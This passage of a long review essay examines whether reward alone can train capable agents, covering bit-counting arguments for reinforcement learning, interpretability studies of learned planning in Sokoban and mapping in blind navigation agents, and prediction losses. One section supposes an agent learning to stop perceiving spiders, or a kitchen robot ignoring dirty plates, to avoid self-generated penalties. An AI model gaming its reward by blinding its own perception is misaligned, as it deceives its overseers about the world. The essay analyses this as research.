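| Reinforcement learning on the hardest tasks | One pass-or-fail result per million tokens | Less than 0.000001 bits |

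Ord had to guess some of the inputs, because companies rarely publish the lengths of their training runs. He based the 10,000-token figure on DeepSeek-R1, which used 12,000 tokens per problem in a mathematics competition, and later 23,000. The million-token figure is his rough estimate for software tasks that would take a person an hour or two. To check the 3-bit figure, he assumed that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token.

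All of these figures are upper limits, and Ord warns that a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. Information also varies in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly matters. He suspects that reinforcement learning can still produce great skill at the tasks it trains, but that the shortage of information will keep the range of skills narrow.

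In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues tested a consequence of the count, which is that if reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small set of weights should be able to store all of it. The LoRA method keeps the original weights $W$ fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to $W$. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, this comes to about 320,000 bits.

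In reinforcement learning, the smallest version of LoRA trained only 3 million parameters but matched the accuracy of training the whole network. In supervised learning, small versions fell behind once the data exceeded what they could store. At one bit per attempt, DeepSeek-R1-Zero received 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million attempts.

This result fits the counting argument but only weakly tests the exact numbers. Three million parameters at 16 bits each can hold 48 million bits, so the model could have absorbed 100 times more information than Schulman and colleagues estimated and the small version might still have performed as well.

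One bit per attempt is also generous. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average for the same problem, so it learns nothing when all 32 attempts have the same result. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, all 32 fail 97% of the time. Repeated attempts at one problem may also teach the model little about others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds the difference between a model's average reward on its training problems and on new ones. One part of the bound shrinks with the total number of attempts, but the other depends only on the number of different problems $m$ and the compressed size of the model in bits, $C$. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring smaller terms, the proof gives roughly

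$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2m}}$$

for this second part. With 10,000 problems, it guarantees a difference of at most 0.1 only if $C$ is below about 290 bits. Larger models may generalize well anyway, but 32 attempts per problem don't make this part of the guarantee any stronger.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, tries to explain why reinforcement learning can greatly improve a language model within a few hundred or thousand updates. It suggests that the few bits from reward all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits from predicting text concern something else, and that a strong pre-trained model may need only a small correction. This implies that reward would be a very poor way to learn language from scratch, and that Atari agents needed millions of hours of play because reward had to teach them everything.

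The post also argues from the fact that supervised training on a model's own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives the model a target for every token. This seems to contradict the counts but is compatible with them, because the model wrote the answers itself and their tokens contain almost no new information for it. The only other information is that these answers succeeded and others failed, which a reward also provides.

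### Bootstrapping, denser rewards, curricula and self-play

Defenders of reward can point to several ways to learn more from a rare reward. One is to use bootstrapped value estimates, which Silver and colleagues argue provide "rich secondary signals" for learning. In the row of 20 rooms, a robot could store its first successful run, replay it until every door along the route had a positive value, and then choose the door with the higher value in each room. It would succeed again on the next run, whereas the policy gradient needed another 13,100 runs.

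Bootstrapping combines the one success with what the robot observed about the order of the rooms. It can't create new information about the reward, and it does little to shorten the wait for the first success.

Agents in natural environments may not have to wait as long for a reward. Silver and colleagues point out that rewards there can come at every time step, whereas AlphaZero gets one only at the end of a game. They also state that an agent can't learn from a very long or endless stream of experience without intermediate feedback. If the robot received a reward for each correct door, half of its random choices would earn one, and it would start to learn by policy gradient in its first few runs.

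But more frequent rewards don't necessarily carry much more information. A squirrel's hunger changes slowly, so the squirrel can predict it almost perfectly from one second to the next. Measuring reward on a finer scale may not help much either. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

Somebody also has to design the denser reward. To reward the robot for each correct door, the designer must already know which doors are correct. A cruder reward for getting closer to the exit could keep the robot in a dead end that is near the exit but walled off from it. Animals inherit helpful reward signals such as pain and the taste of sugar, but these took many generations to evolve.

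A curriculum, a sequence of tasks that get harder, can produce early successes without changing the reward. The designer could start the robot in the last room, where it has an even chance of choosing the exit. Once the robot has learned that door, it starts one room further back. If one success is enough to learn each door, the robot needs an average of two runs per room, or 40 runs instead of about a million. The designer also has to know where the exit is and be able to put the robot next to it.

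Self-play provides a curriculum automatically, because the opponent improves along with the program. When a Go program plays against a copy of itself, each side wins about half the time, so the result carries nearly a full bit. This is true even of the first game between two beginners, because one of them has to win. The limit is still one bit per game, but AlphaZero also trained its network to match the moves its search selected, which gave it a target at every position. That search depended on rules the designers had supplied. Self-play also needs a suitable contest, and tasks such as cleaning a kitchen don't obviously provide one.

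### What observations add

The count of reward bits measures what an agent learns about which behaviour succeeds. It doesn't measure what the agent could learn from its observations about how the world works. Let $W$ stand for the unknown facts about the world, $\tau$ for everything the agent observes and does during a run, and $R$ for the final pass-or-fail reward. The information that the run provides about the world is

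$$I(\tau, R; W) = I(\tau; W) + I(R; W \mid \tau)$$

The second term is the information that the reward adds to the observations, and it can't exceed one bit. The first term has no such limit and can be large even if the run fails.

The row of rooms shows how much this matters. Suppose the rooms look different, and the robot remembers where each door led. It takes a door it knows leads onward, or an untried door if it knows of none, and never reuses a door that took it back to the first room. Every failed run reveals at least one new wrong door. There are only 20 wrong doors, so the robot gets out by its 21st run at the latest. It receives no reward before then, yet it has learned almost everything it needs. If somebody covered the camera, the robot couldn't tell where a door had led and would be back to trying sequences of 20 doors, even though the reward is the same.

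Someone has to give this robot a rule for exploring. The robot also has to recognize the rooms, which is much of the difficulty in a real building. But the example shows that a rare reward does not by itself imply a million failed runs.

A plain policy gradient would gain nothing from the uncovered camera before the first success. After that, the images help to determine the direction of each update, while the reward sets only its size. The reward therefore contributes at most one bit per run, but the weights may also change in ways that reflect thousands of images. Much of that extra change could be accidental, since the update strengthens whatever the robot happened to do in front of each image and doesn't train it to predict anything.

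Silver and colleagues answer the charge of an "impoverished" reward partly by pointing to the agent's observations, and learning by watching other agents can be extremely efficient. A robot that saw another walk through all 20 rooms would learn every correct door from a single run, provided it knew that the other robot had reached the exit. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee efficient learning. They treat it as a challenge to accept, and they worry that researchers who simplify the problem will merely avoid its difficulties. Their answer explains why the reward count doesn't limit the whole agent, but it doesn't estimate how fast such an agent would learn.

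### Which learners the counting argument constrains

The argument applies most strongly to a learner that starts with random weights, receives one pass-or-fail result after a long run, and changes its weights only in proportion to that result. It first has to succeed by chance, and each run gives it at most one bit of information about success. Teaching it to see and understand its surroundings would therefore take a very large number of runs.

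An agent that learns values by bootstrapping can learn even from transitions on runs that earn no reward. But it learns only what helps to predict reward, and it has nothing to predict until it has received some. An agent that trains a world model on its observations can learn about its surroundings from the start, and needs reward only to find out what to aim for. For a pre-trained language model, the amount of information in the reward limits how much reward can add, but the model has already learned a great deal from text.

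LeCun's own design relies even less on reward. In the 2026 slides, a planner searches for actions that minimize a task cost, subject to other costs that serve as safety guardrails. The planner can calculate these costs from the predicted outcome, so it doesn't have to discover by trial and error what counts as success. It still pursues an objective, and Silver and colleagues also allow an agent to learn a model and plan with it. LeCun disagrees with them mainly about whether reward should drive the learning.

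The counts are therefore strong evidence that reward alone is an inefficient training signal. They don't affect the demand claim, which is about which abilities high reward requires, not how an agent gets them. They also don't show that learning from reward alone is impossible, only that it takes at least a certain number of runs. At one bit per run, a robot that takes ten minutes to cross a maze would need 19 years of continuous practice to receive a million bits. A computer that simulates thousands of mazes at once could finish the same number of runs in a few days.

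## What agents trained on reward alone have learned

Several groups have trained agents in simulators for hundreds of millions or billions of steps, with no loss term for predicting observations, and then looked inside the networks for the abilities the learning conjecture predicts. They have studied planning most closely in the puzzle game Sokoban.

### A puzzle that punishes short-sighted moves

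In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull boxes, so if it pushes one into the wrong corner, the box stays there and the agent can no longer solve the level.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained agents on this game with an actor–critic method. Every change to the weights came from reward, either directly or through value estimates. The agent received 10 for completing a level, 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, −1 for each box it pushed off one, and −0.01 at every step. The median training level takes 30 steps to solve, so about 26 of the 30 rewards in a typical solution are just the −0.01 step penalty. The reward is therefore sparse, but a beginner can earn points for single boxes long before it can place all four. The agents trained for a billion steps on 900,000 levels.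 An attempt could last at most 120 steps, so they made at least 8.3 million attempts.

The most successful network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, has a memory laid out like the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. The network updates this memory three times before each move. It uses small filters called kernels, the same ones everywhere on the board, to compute a square's new numbers from the old numbers on that square and its neighbours. This layout suits a game in which a push affects only adjacent squares, although Guez and colleagues did not build in a world model or a search procedure.

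| Network | Test levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, designed to simulate possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a board-shaped memory | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC, structured like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
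| Value iteration network, structured like a planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The three networks with planning built into their structure did worse than the DRC, so the DRC's advantage didn't come from a planning algorithm supplied by its designers. The shape of its memory mattered a great deal, since a recurrent network without that shape left 26% of the levels unsolved. The ResNet carries nothing over from one move to the next, yet it solved 96% of the levels, nearly as many as the DRC, which is a reason not to infer too much from scores.

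Guez and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of planning. When they held the DRC still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, giving it more time to compute but no new information, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. It also generalized well. After training on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. When trained on 1,000 levels, it solved a smaller share of its training levels than it had with 10,000. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large collection contains enough easy levels to lead an agent gradually towards the hard ones. If so, variety in the environment helped the agent find rewards as well as generalize.

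All of this is evidence from behaviour, and a large set of learned rules of thumb might behave the same way.

### Reading a plan out of the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC for 250 million steps and examined its memory to find out whether the agent forms plans, whether it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and whether the plans influence its actions.

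They began by recording thousands of games and labelling every square at every step with what happened there later. One label gave the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or "never" if it wouldn't. Another gave the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. If the agent went on to push a box two squares right onto a target, the first label would be "right" for both the box's starting square and the one after it.

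They then trained probes to predict these labels from the network's memory. A probe is a very simple classifier. If $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square, the probe computes a score for each label $k$,

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and picks the label with the highest score. Only the probe's weights $w_k$ change during this training, so the network stays as it was. With five labels and 32 numbers, a probe has just 160 weights.

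To check whether the probes predicted well because they had learned to solve Sokoban themselves, Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the board instead of the network's memory. These did far worse. Giving probes the memory for the eight surrounding squares, as well as for the square itself, hardly improved their predictions. The network had therefore already computed where each box would go and stored the answer at the matching place in its memory.

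The arrows across all the squares give a picture of the plan, and they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues followed these arrows through the first few updates of a level. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In one level, the arrows first traced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then a longer one. In another, the planned target for a box changed. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions with steadily increasing accuracy. The examples of revision are persuasive, but Bush and colleagues chose them by eye.

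### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

A probe can detect information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the memory and watched what the agent did. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. On the squares of the short route they added the probe's weights for "never" to the stored numbers, and at the start of the long route they added the weights for the direction leading into it:

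$$g' = g + w_k$$

An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The comparison edits were of similar size but used the weights of untrained, random probes. There were 200 levels for each kind of route.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
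| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any large disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. Their success also varied widely from one random probe to another. The edits to the box's route in the third layer are the clearest evidence, because random edits there almost never worked. After successful edits, the arrows elsewhere on the board also changed to fit the new route, which suggests that the network had made a new plan around the edit.

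These were simple, purpose-built levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on standard levels that an agent can't solve greedily. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements up to 50 steps ahead. When they edited the agent's memory to send a box in a different direction, the agent pushed it that way 49% of the time. In 82% of cases, the edit worked for at least one of the three other directions. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. If they stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it.

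Training on reward also taught the network when to delay an irreversible move and keep planning, although no part of the reward was specifically for planning. At the start of some levels, the agent walks in a small circle without touching a box. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1 in these experiments, so a two-step cycle increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of earning the 10 points for completing the level by more than two percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles. The network's plan was worse than usual when a cycle began, and it improved faster during the cycle than at comparable moments in other games. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.

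### How the network extends and abandons a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to work out much of the algorithm from the weights of a network trained for 2 billion steps. The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, which gives 96 channels in total. The researchers could read planned movements directly from 59 of them, without a probe. In a "right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box on that square will go right.

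To test this reading, they stopped groups of channels from carrying information from one step to the next. The share of levels solved fell by 58% when they did this to the 59 path channels, by 41% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random, and by 10% when they did it to the 37 other channels.

The network builds a path in the following way:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board place short path segments next to the boxes and the targets.
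2. Other kernels extend each segment by a square at a time. If the "right" channel is active on a square, the forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel extends paths from the targets in the opposite direction.
3. Walls produce negative values, which stop a path and can spread back along it.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

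The extension kernels are a partial world model because they encode where a box will be after each kind of push. The network learned them without being trained to predict the next board.

The network also revises its plan when a path hits a wall. In one level, the path growing back from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight up or turn. It went straight because the kernels for straight paths have larger weights than those for turns. Further on, it turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the path to the junction and weakened the straight branch, so the other branch replaced it and eventually met the path from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew its path straight through the wall.

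As one would expect, strengthening the extension kernels let the network solve larger levels. The original network, trained only on 10-by-10 boards, failed on zigzag corridors in grids of 16 by 16 or larger, however long it ran. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25, and multiplying them by 1.4 let it solve one 40-by-40 level. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, contained the same kinds of channels and kernels, so the algorithm was not peculiar to one training run.

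### Whether the network compares outcomes

The network can represent two routes for the same box at once, so it has candidate plans, and it predicts where each push would move the box. It's less clear that it evaluates the results, which planning requires.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked in the network for a stored estimate of how good each plan was and didn't find one. The benefit of extra thinking time was also unrelated to how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

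The 2025 analysis partly revises this conclusion. A path's strength works somewhat like a value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network chooses the stronger path. But it doesn't measure expected return. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer path would be weaker if it did, and Taufeeque and colleagues found no such difference. The network usually picks the shorter path only because that path takes fewer updates to connect a box to a target. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

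The network does plan, but it evaluates its options crudely. It checks whether a route is possible and takes the first route it completes. This is enough to solve nearly all the training levels, so comparing routes more exactly would have earned little extra reward. Whether such a planner also counts as a learned optimizer depends on whether it represents an objective.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

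A Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step, so it never has to remember where the walls are. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied agents that had to remember almost everything. The agents moved through simulated copies of real houses towards a point given as a distance and direction from the start. They had no camera or sense of touch, and knew only their position and heading relative to the start. If an agent tried to move forward and its position hardly changed, it could infer that it had hit something.

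The agents used a standard recurrent network, with no map-like structure built into its memory and no auxiliary losses. But the simulator supplied exact positions, so the agents didn't have to learn to track their location.

They also had a great deal of help from the reward. For every action except stopping, an agent received

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1} - 0.001$$

where $d_t$ is the length in metres of the shortest walkable path to the goal. Stopping at the goal earned 2.5. Suppose the goal is just behind a wall and the shortest way round is 10 metres. A step of 0.25 metres towards the door earns 0.249, even if it takes the agent further from the goal in a straight line, while pushing against the wall earns −0.001. The simulator can calculate this reward only because it has a complete map of the house. Training lasted about 2 billion steps in 483 houses, so the agents received feedback based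 on those maps at almost every one of 2 billion steps.

The reward isn't an input to the network, and the agents received none when Wijmans and colleagues tested them in new houses. An agent could therefore learn a new house's layout only from its own movements there. Training on reward had taught the network how to gather and store this information.

The agents reached the goal on 95% of runs in new houses. Wijmans and colleagues also scored each successful run by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the agent's path. Failures scored 0, and the average over all runs was 63%. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46%, even though it was told which way to turn at each wall. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance improved as agents could remember more of the run, up to about 1,000 steps.

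To find out what was in the memory, they let one agent cross a house, then copied its final memory into a second agent with the same starting point and goal. They had trained the second agent to use such memories, but only in other houses. It scored 85%. Some of this gain didn't come from the memory, because they left out the 5% of runs on which the first agent had failed. A fairer comparison is with agents that did the same task with an empty memory or one produced by an untrained network, both of which scored 13 points lower.

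Instead of retracing the first agent's steps, the second agent skipped detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first had never visited. It did equally well when it had to travel from the goal back to the start. A map would explain this behavior, unlike a stored list of turns. Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw the floor plan from the first agent's memory. The drawn and real free space overlapped by 32.5% of their combined area, compared with 12.5% when the plan was drawn from an untrained network's memory. The drawings are rough, and some of their accuracy comes from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general.

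The maps kept only what the task required. An agent's past positions were harder to recover from its memory if they lay on a detour that led nowhere than if they did not.

Wijmans and colleagues found much weaker evidence of maps in agents that had a depth camera. Floor plans reconstructed from the trained agent's memory scored slightly lower on the overlap measure than those from an untrained network's memory (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on another measure of accuracy (61.8% against 53.1%). The researchers suspect that an agent that can see the next doorway needs a detailed map less. Agents that have only one house to learn may also need one less. Blind agents trained in a single house, with a fixed coordinate system, took nearly perfect paths there but failed on every run in a new house, because they had memorized routes instead of learning to explore.

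These results fit the theorems on world models, under which an agent needs to know only what its tasks depend on. They also show that an experimenter who changes what the agent can sense could easily miss a necessary ability or wrongly expect one.

### AlphaZero, MuZero and supplied search

AlphaZero's network trained on the results of its games and on the moves chosen by Monte Carlo tree search, a method its designers supplied along with the rules. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows a promising line of play to a position it hasn't examined, uses the network to evaluate that position, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. It uses a formula to choose which line to try next.

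AlphaZero had to learn which positions are good. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed its network for ideas that human players use, such as passed pawns, king safety and piece mobility. The probes identified many of these more accurately from the network's internal activations than from the board itself, which means that the network had partly computed them. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it can't have learned these ideas by imitation.

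The ideas also developed in a recognizable order. Early in training, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material, the pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important much later. This order did not repeat the history of human chess, but a second training run developed in nearly the same way, so the order seems to come more from the game and the training method than from chance.

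McGrath and colleagues point out that their probes show correlation, not causation. They didn't edit the network's representation of king safety to see whether its moves would change, the way Bush and colleagues did with plans in Sokoban. Their results are therefore good evidence that the network contains this information, but weaker evidence that it uses it to choose moves.

MuZero uses the same kind of search as AlphaZero, but it has to learn its model of the environment instead of being given one. Such a model can be value equivalent to the real environment without being accurate about everything. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* divides search algorithms into components, which lets us compare what designers supplied with what training produced.

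| | AlphaZero | MuZero | Sokoban DRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of each move | Supplied rules | Learned model | Partly learned, in the extension kernels |
| Search procedure | Supplied | Supplied | Learned |
| Choice of what to examine next | Supplied formula with learned estimates | Supplied formula with learned estimates | Learned |
| Evaluation of outcomes | Learned | Learned | Learned, but crude |

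AlphaZero and MuZero are therefore evidence that training can produce the knowledge a planner needs, but not that it can produce planning itself. Both search from the start of training, however bad their estimates are, whereas the Sokoban network had to learn to search.

Learned search isn't necessarily worse than hand-written search. Bush and colleagues note that DRC agents have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban. But hand-written search can still solve more levels when given enough time. Guez and colleagues report that on the hardest set of levels, a deeper version of the DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a hand-written tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

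### How much the simulators made easier

These experiments provide the least evidence about perception. The Sokoban agents saw clean grids in which every wall, box and target always looks the same, AlphaZero received the position of every piece, and the blind agents had no visual input. The DRC also achieved record scores on three of five Atari games, so reward can train a network to extract what it needs from a game screen. The navigation agents with depth cameras found their way almost perfectly in scanned houses, but a depth camera measures distances directly, and the task doesn't require an agent to recognize objects.

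The case for world knowledge is stronger. Training on reward led one network to encode how boxes move in Sokoban and another to record the layout of unfamiliar houses, although neither was trained to predict its next observation. In both cases the knowledge was specific to the task. Encoding where a pushed box will go doesn't imply any knowledge of weight, friction or what boxes are for, and Sokoban gives no reward for learning about them.

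The detailed evidence for planning comes from one game, Sokoban. It is unusually easy to plan in, because the agent sees the whole board, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and each push has a predictable, local effect. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, and in a ResNet trained on Sokoban, so a memory laid out like the board isn't essential. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

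The amount of experience required is a serious limit outside a simulator. At one step per second, a robot would take 63 years to complete 2 billion steps. Wijmans and colleagues ran 256 simulated agents at once, but a fleet of 256 robots would still need three months without stopping for charging or repairs. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which doesn't guarantee efficiency, but a claim about what agents can learn "in practice" should also be realistic for robots.

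Shaped reward raises a different problem, because if a robot's designers already had a map of the building, the robot wouldn't need to learn to make its own. The blind agents show that a network can learn to build maps without having to copy one, but not that it would do so if its only reward came from reaching the goal, as in the argument about sparse reward. Sokoban is closer to that situation, though the agent still earned a point for each box.

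Designers also supplied the variety, with 900,000 puzzles and 483 houses. Agents trained with too little variety learned less. The Sokoban agent with 1,000 levels struggled to find rewards, and the blind agent trained in one house learned nothing it could use elsewhere. Silver and colleagues expect a rich environment to supply such variety by itself. In these experiments, people collected the puzzles and houses in advance, divided training into short episodes and let the agent start again after every mistake.

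## What self-supervised prediction adds to reward

The Sokoban and navigation agents learned plans and maps without being trained to predict observations. Researchers often add a loss for predicting observations anyway, usually because agents then need less experience. Byrnes instead argues for one on the grounds that an agent that trains its perception on reward may learn to see what is pleasant rather than what is there.

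### The camper and the spider

*Reward Is Not Enough* describes a camper, Ned, whose brain follows a single learning rule. When something very bad happens, the rule traces the event back through the whole brain and adjusts every connection to make such events less likely in similar situations. While camping in the outback, Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The rule makes him less keen to camp there again, as its designer wanted, but also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling or to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

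Ned's brain has a problem with credit assignment, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) describes as associating actions with their long-term consequences. The learning rule penalizes seeing the spider as well as going camping.

Byrnes takes his remedy from *The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019), which divides an agent into two parts. The instrumental part learns to take actions that get reward, while the epistemic part learns only to predict accurately. Demski separates them because prediction is easier to correct. The next image shows what the agent should have predicted, but the reward for an action doesn't show what reward another action would have brought. An agent can get round this by first learning to predict and then using its predictions to judge its actions, as an actor–critic agent does with its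 critic.

### When reward would teach an agent not to see

Failing to see a real spider also has consequences, and an agent that maximizes reward should learn from them. Suppose that Ned recognizes a spider with probability $p$, and that a single weight controls $p$, as at junction A in the maze. If he recognizes the spider, he gets up and moves, which costs him 1. If he doesn't, it bites him, which costs 5. The average policy-gradient update to the weight is

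$$p(1-p)\,[(-1) - (-5)] = 4p(1-p)$$

This is positive unless $p$ is already 0 or 1, so on average Ned learns to see spiders better.

Single updates can still go the wrong way. Suppose $p$ starts at 0.9, the step size is 1 and there is no baseline. Every sighting ends in a return of −1, which makes seeing less likely. About half the time, Ned's first five encounters are all sightings, which lower $p$ to 0.83. The first bite then pushes it above 0.99. Demski says of policy gradients in general that such errors are noise that should eventually cancel out. A baseline would also help. If Ned expects a return of −1.4, the average at $p = 0.9$, a sighting counts as +0.4 and a bite as −3.6, so both push $p$ up.

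The errors cancel only if Ned meets many spiders and survives them, because an animal that dies of its first bite learns nothing from it. The discount factor also has to be high enough. If the bite comes an hour after the spider appears and the agent looks only two seconds ahead, its updates will reflect the fright but not the bite.

Better credit assignment would not help if the reward itself depended on what Ned believed. Suppose the penalty of 1 is for a fright, which his brain generates whenever his visual system reports a spider, and that an unseen spider has only a one in ten chance of biting him. Ned then loses 1 for each spider he sees and an average of 0.5 for each one he doesn't. Blindness maximizes this reward, so a more efficient learner would go blind sooner. A kitchen robot would have the same problem if it lost a point for every dirty plate its own vision detected. Silver and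 colleagues avoid this in their example by having people inspect the kitchen.

The failure also depends on which part of the brain produces the fright. Byrnes thinks that the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate rewards, do little or no learning. If the brainstem detected spiders independently, Ned would still get a fright after the rest of his brain had stopped recognizing them. He could still avoid the fright by closing his eyes, and Demski's division does not rule that out, because the instrumental part controls actions such as opening his eyes. An accurate epistemic part could at most predict that a bite was likely to follow.

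### Predicting reward and wishing for it

Wishful thinking is a practical problem for agents that learn inside their own world models. If the actor's objective could change the model's weights, training might raise the predicted return most easily by making the model predict rewards that will never come. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) prevent this in their agent DreamerV2 by keeping the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn from imagined sequences, an arrangement close to Demski's division.

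Reward still trains DreamerV2's world model, because the model has to predict it. For a model with weights $\phi$, a predicted reward $\hat r_\phi$ and a real reward $r$, the safe objective and the wishful one are

$$\min_\phi\,(\hat r_\phi - r)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\phi\,\hat r_\phi$$

If spiders bite, a model trained to predict reward accurately learns to expect −5, while one trained to hold pleasant beliefs learns to expect something nicer. Byrnes's example is therefore an argument against training beliefs to be pleasant, not against training them on reward, since reward also trains the accurate prediction of a bite.

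Keeping beliefs separate has another advantage. If getting up loses Ned 1 unit of reward and a bite loses him 5, he should get up whenever the probability of a spider is above 0.2. A brain that trained everything on reward might achieve this by "seeing" a spider at any probability above 0.2. If he then moved to a place where a bite lost him only 2, the right threshold would be 0.5, and his brain would have to retrain its vision. A brain that stored the probability could just change the threshold.

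Demski isn't satisfied with the division. An agent has limited computing power and should spend it on predicting important things, but letting practical concerns influence the epistemic part risks corrupting it. Demski also treats evolution as a counterexample, since it improves organisms directly through reproductive success, without a separate prediction system. But an animal can't learn that way during its life, because the method requires it to die. Demski presents this part of the argument as intuition and conjecture.

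### What brains seem to do

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes writes that low-level sensory areas of real brains seem to learn purely by prediction. Some higher visual areas seem to receive a separate reward for attending to anything important, good or bad. Other areas, such as the amygdala, which helps assess situations, seem to have their own training signals.

*Predictive coding in the visual cortex* (Rao and Ballard, 1999) supports the claim about low-level vision. Rao and Ballard trained a network only to predict natural images, and its units came to respond to edges and bars much as cells in the visual cortex do. This shows that learning to predict can produce such responses, but not that it does so in the brain.

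Reward seems to affect early vision as well. In *Reward timing in the primary visual cortex*, Shuler and Bear (2006) gave rats water at a fixed delay after a flash of light and found that cells in the primary visual cortex came to signal when the water was due. The 2021 paper cites Schaffner, Tobler and colleagues (2021), who argue in *Neural codes in early sensory areas maximize fitness* that codes that maximize expected reward rather than accuracy explain responses in insect retinas and adaptive codes in human vision.

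Evolution probably produced the code in an insect's retina, so that result is compatible with Byrnes's view of learning within a lifetime. The findings in rats and humans are harder to reconcile with his claim that reinforcement learning plays no direct part in early vision. But they don't show that learning from reward leads to wishful thinking. A code that maximizes reward uses its limited precision to avoid mistakes that would greatly reduce reward, such as failing to see a dangerous spider.

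### Adding prediction to agents that learn from reward

Researchers can switch a prediction loss on and off in an artificial agent and compare the results. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. They gave their actor–critic agent, UNREAL, extra training tasks. It learned to change the pixels in different parts of its view as much as possible, and to predict from recent images whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. In a set of three-dimensional maze games, UNREAL learned about ten times faster on average than the same kind of agent without the extra tasks and reached 87% of an expert human's score.

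UNREAL is only partly an example of self-supervised prediction. One of its extra tasks predicts reward, and another maximizes a reward that the program calculates from the image. On a few mazes, Jaderberg and colleagues also tested a purer version whose only extra task was to reconstruct the image. It learned faster at first than an agent with no extra task but finished with lower scores. They suspected that it devoted too much of its network to parts of the image irrelevant to reward.

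MuZero normally trains its world model to predict only rewards, values and the moves that its search selects. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which adds a self-supervised loss to MuZero. This loss compares the model's prediction of the next internal state with the state that the network computes from the real next image. After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero averaged 194% of the human score on 26 Atari games. Removing the self-supervised loss cut the average by more than half.

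EfficientZero differs from MuZero in other ways too. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) note in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that it resets levels early to make its data more varied, which complicates comparisons with other agents. The test that removes only the self-supervised loss is therefore more informative about what that loss adds than EfficientZero's lead over MuZero.

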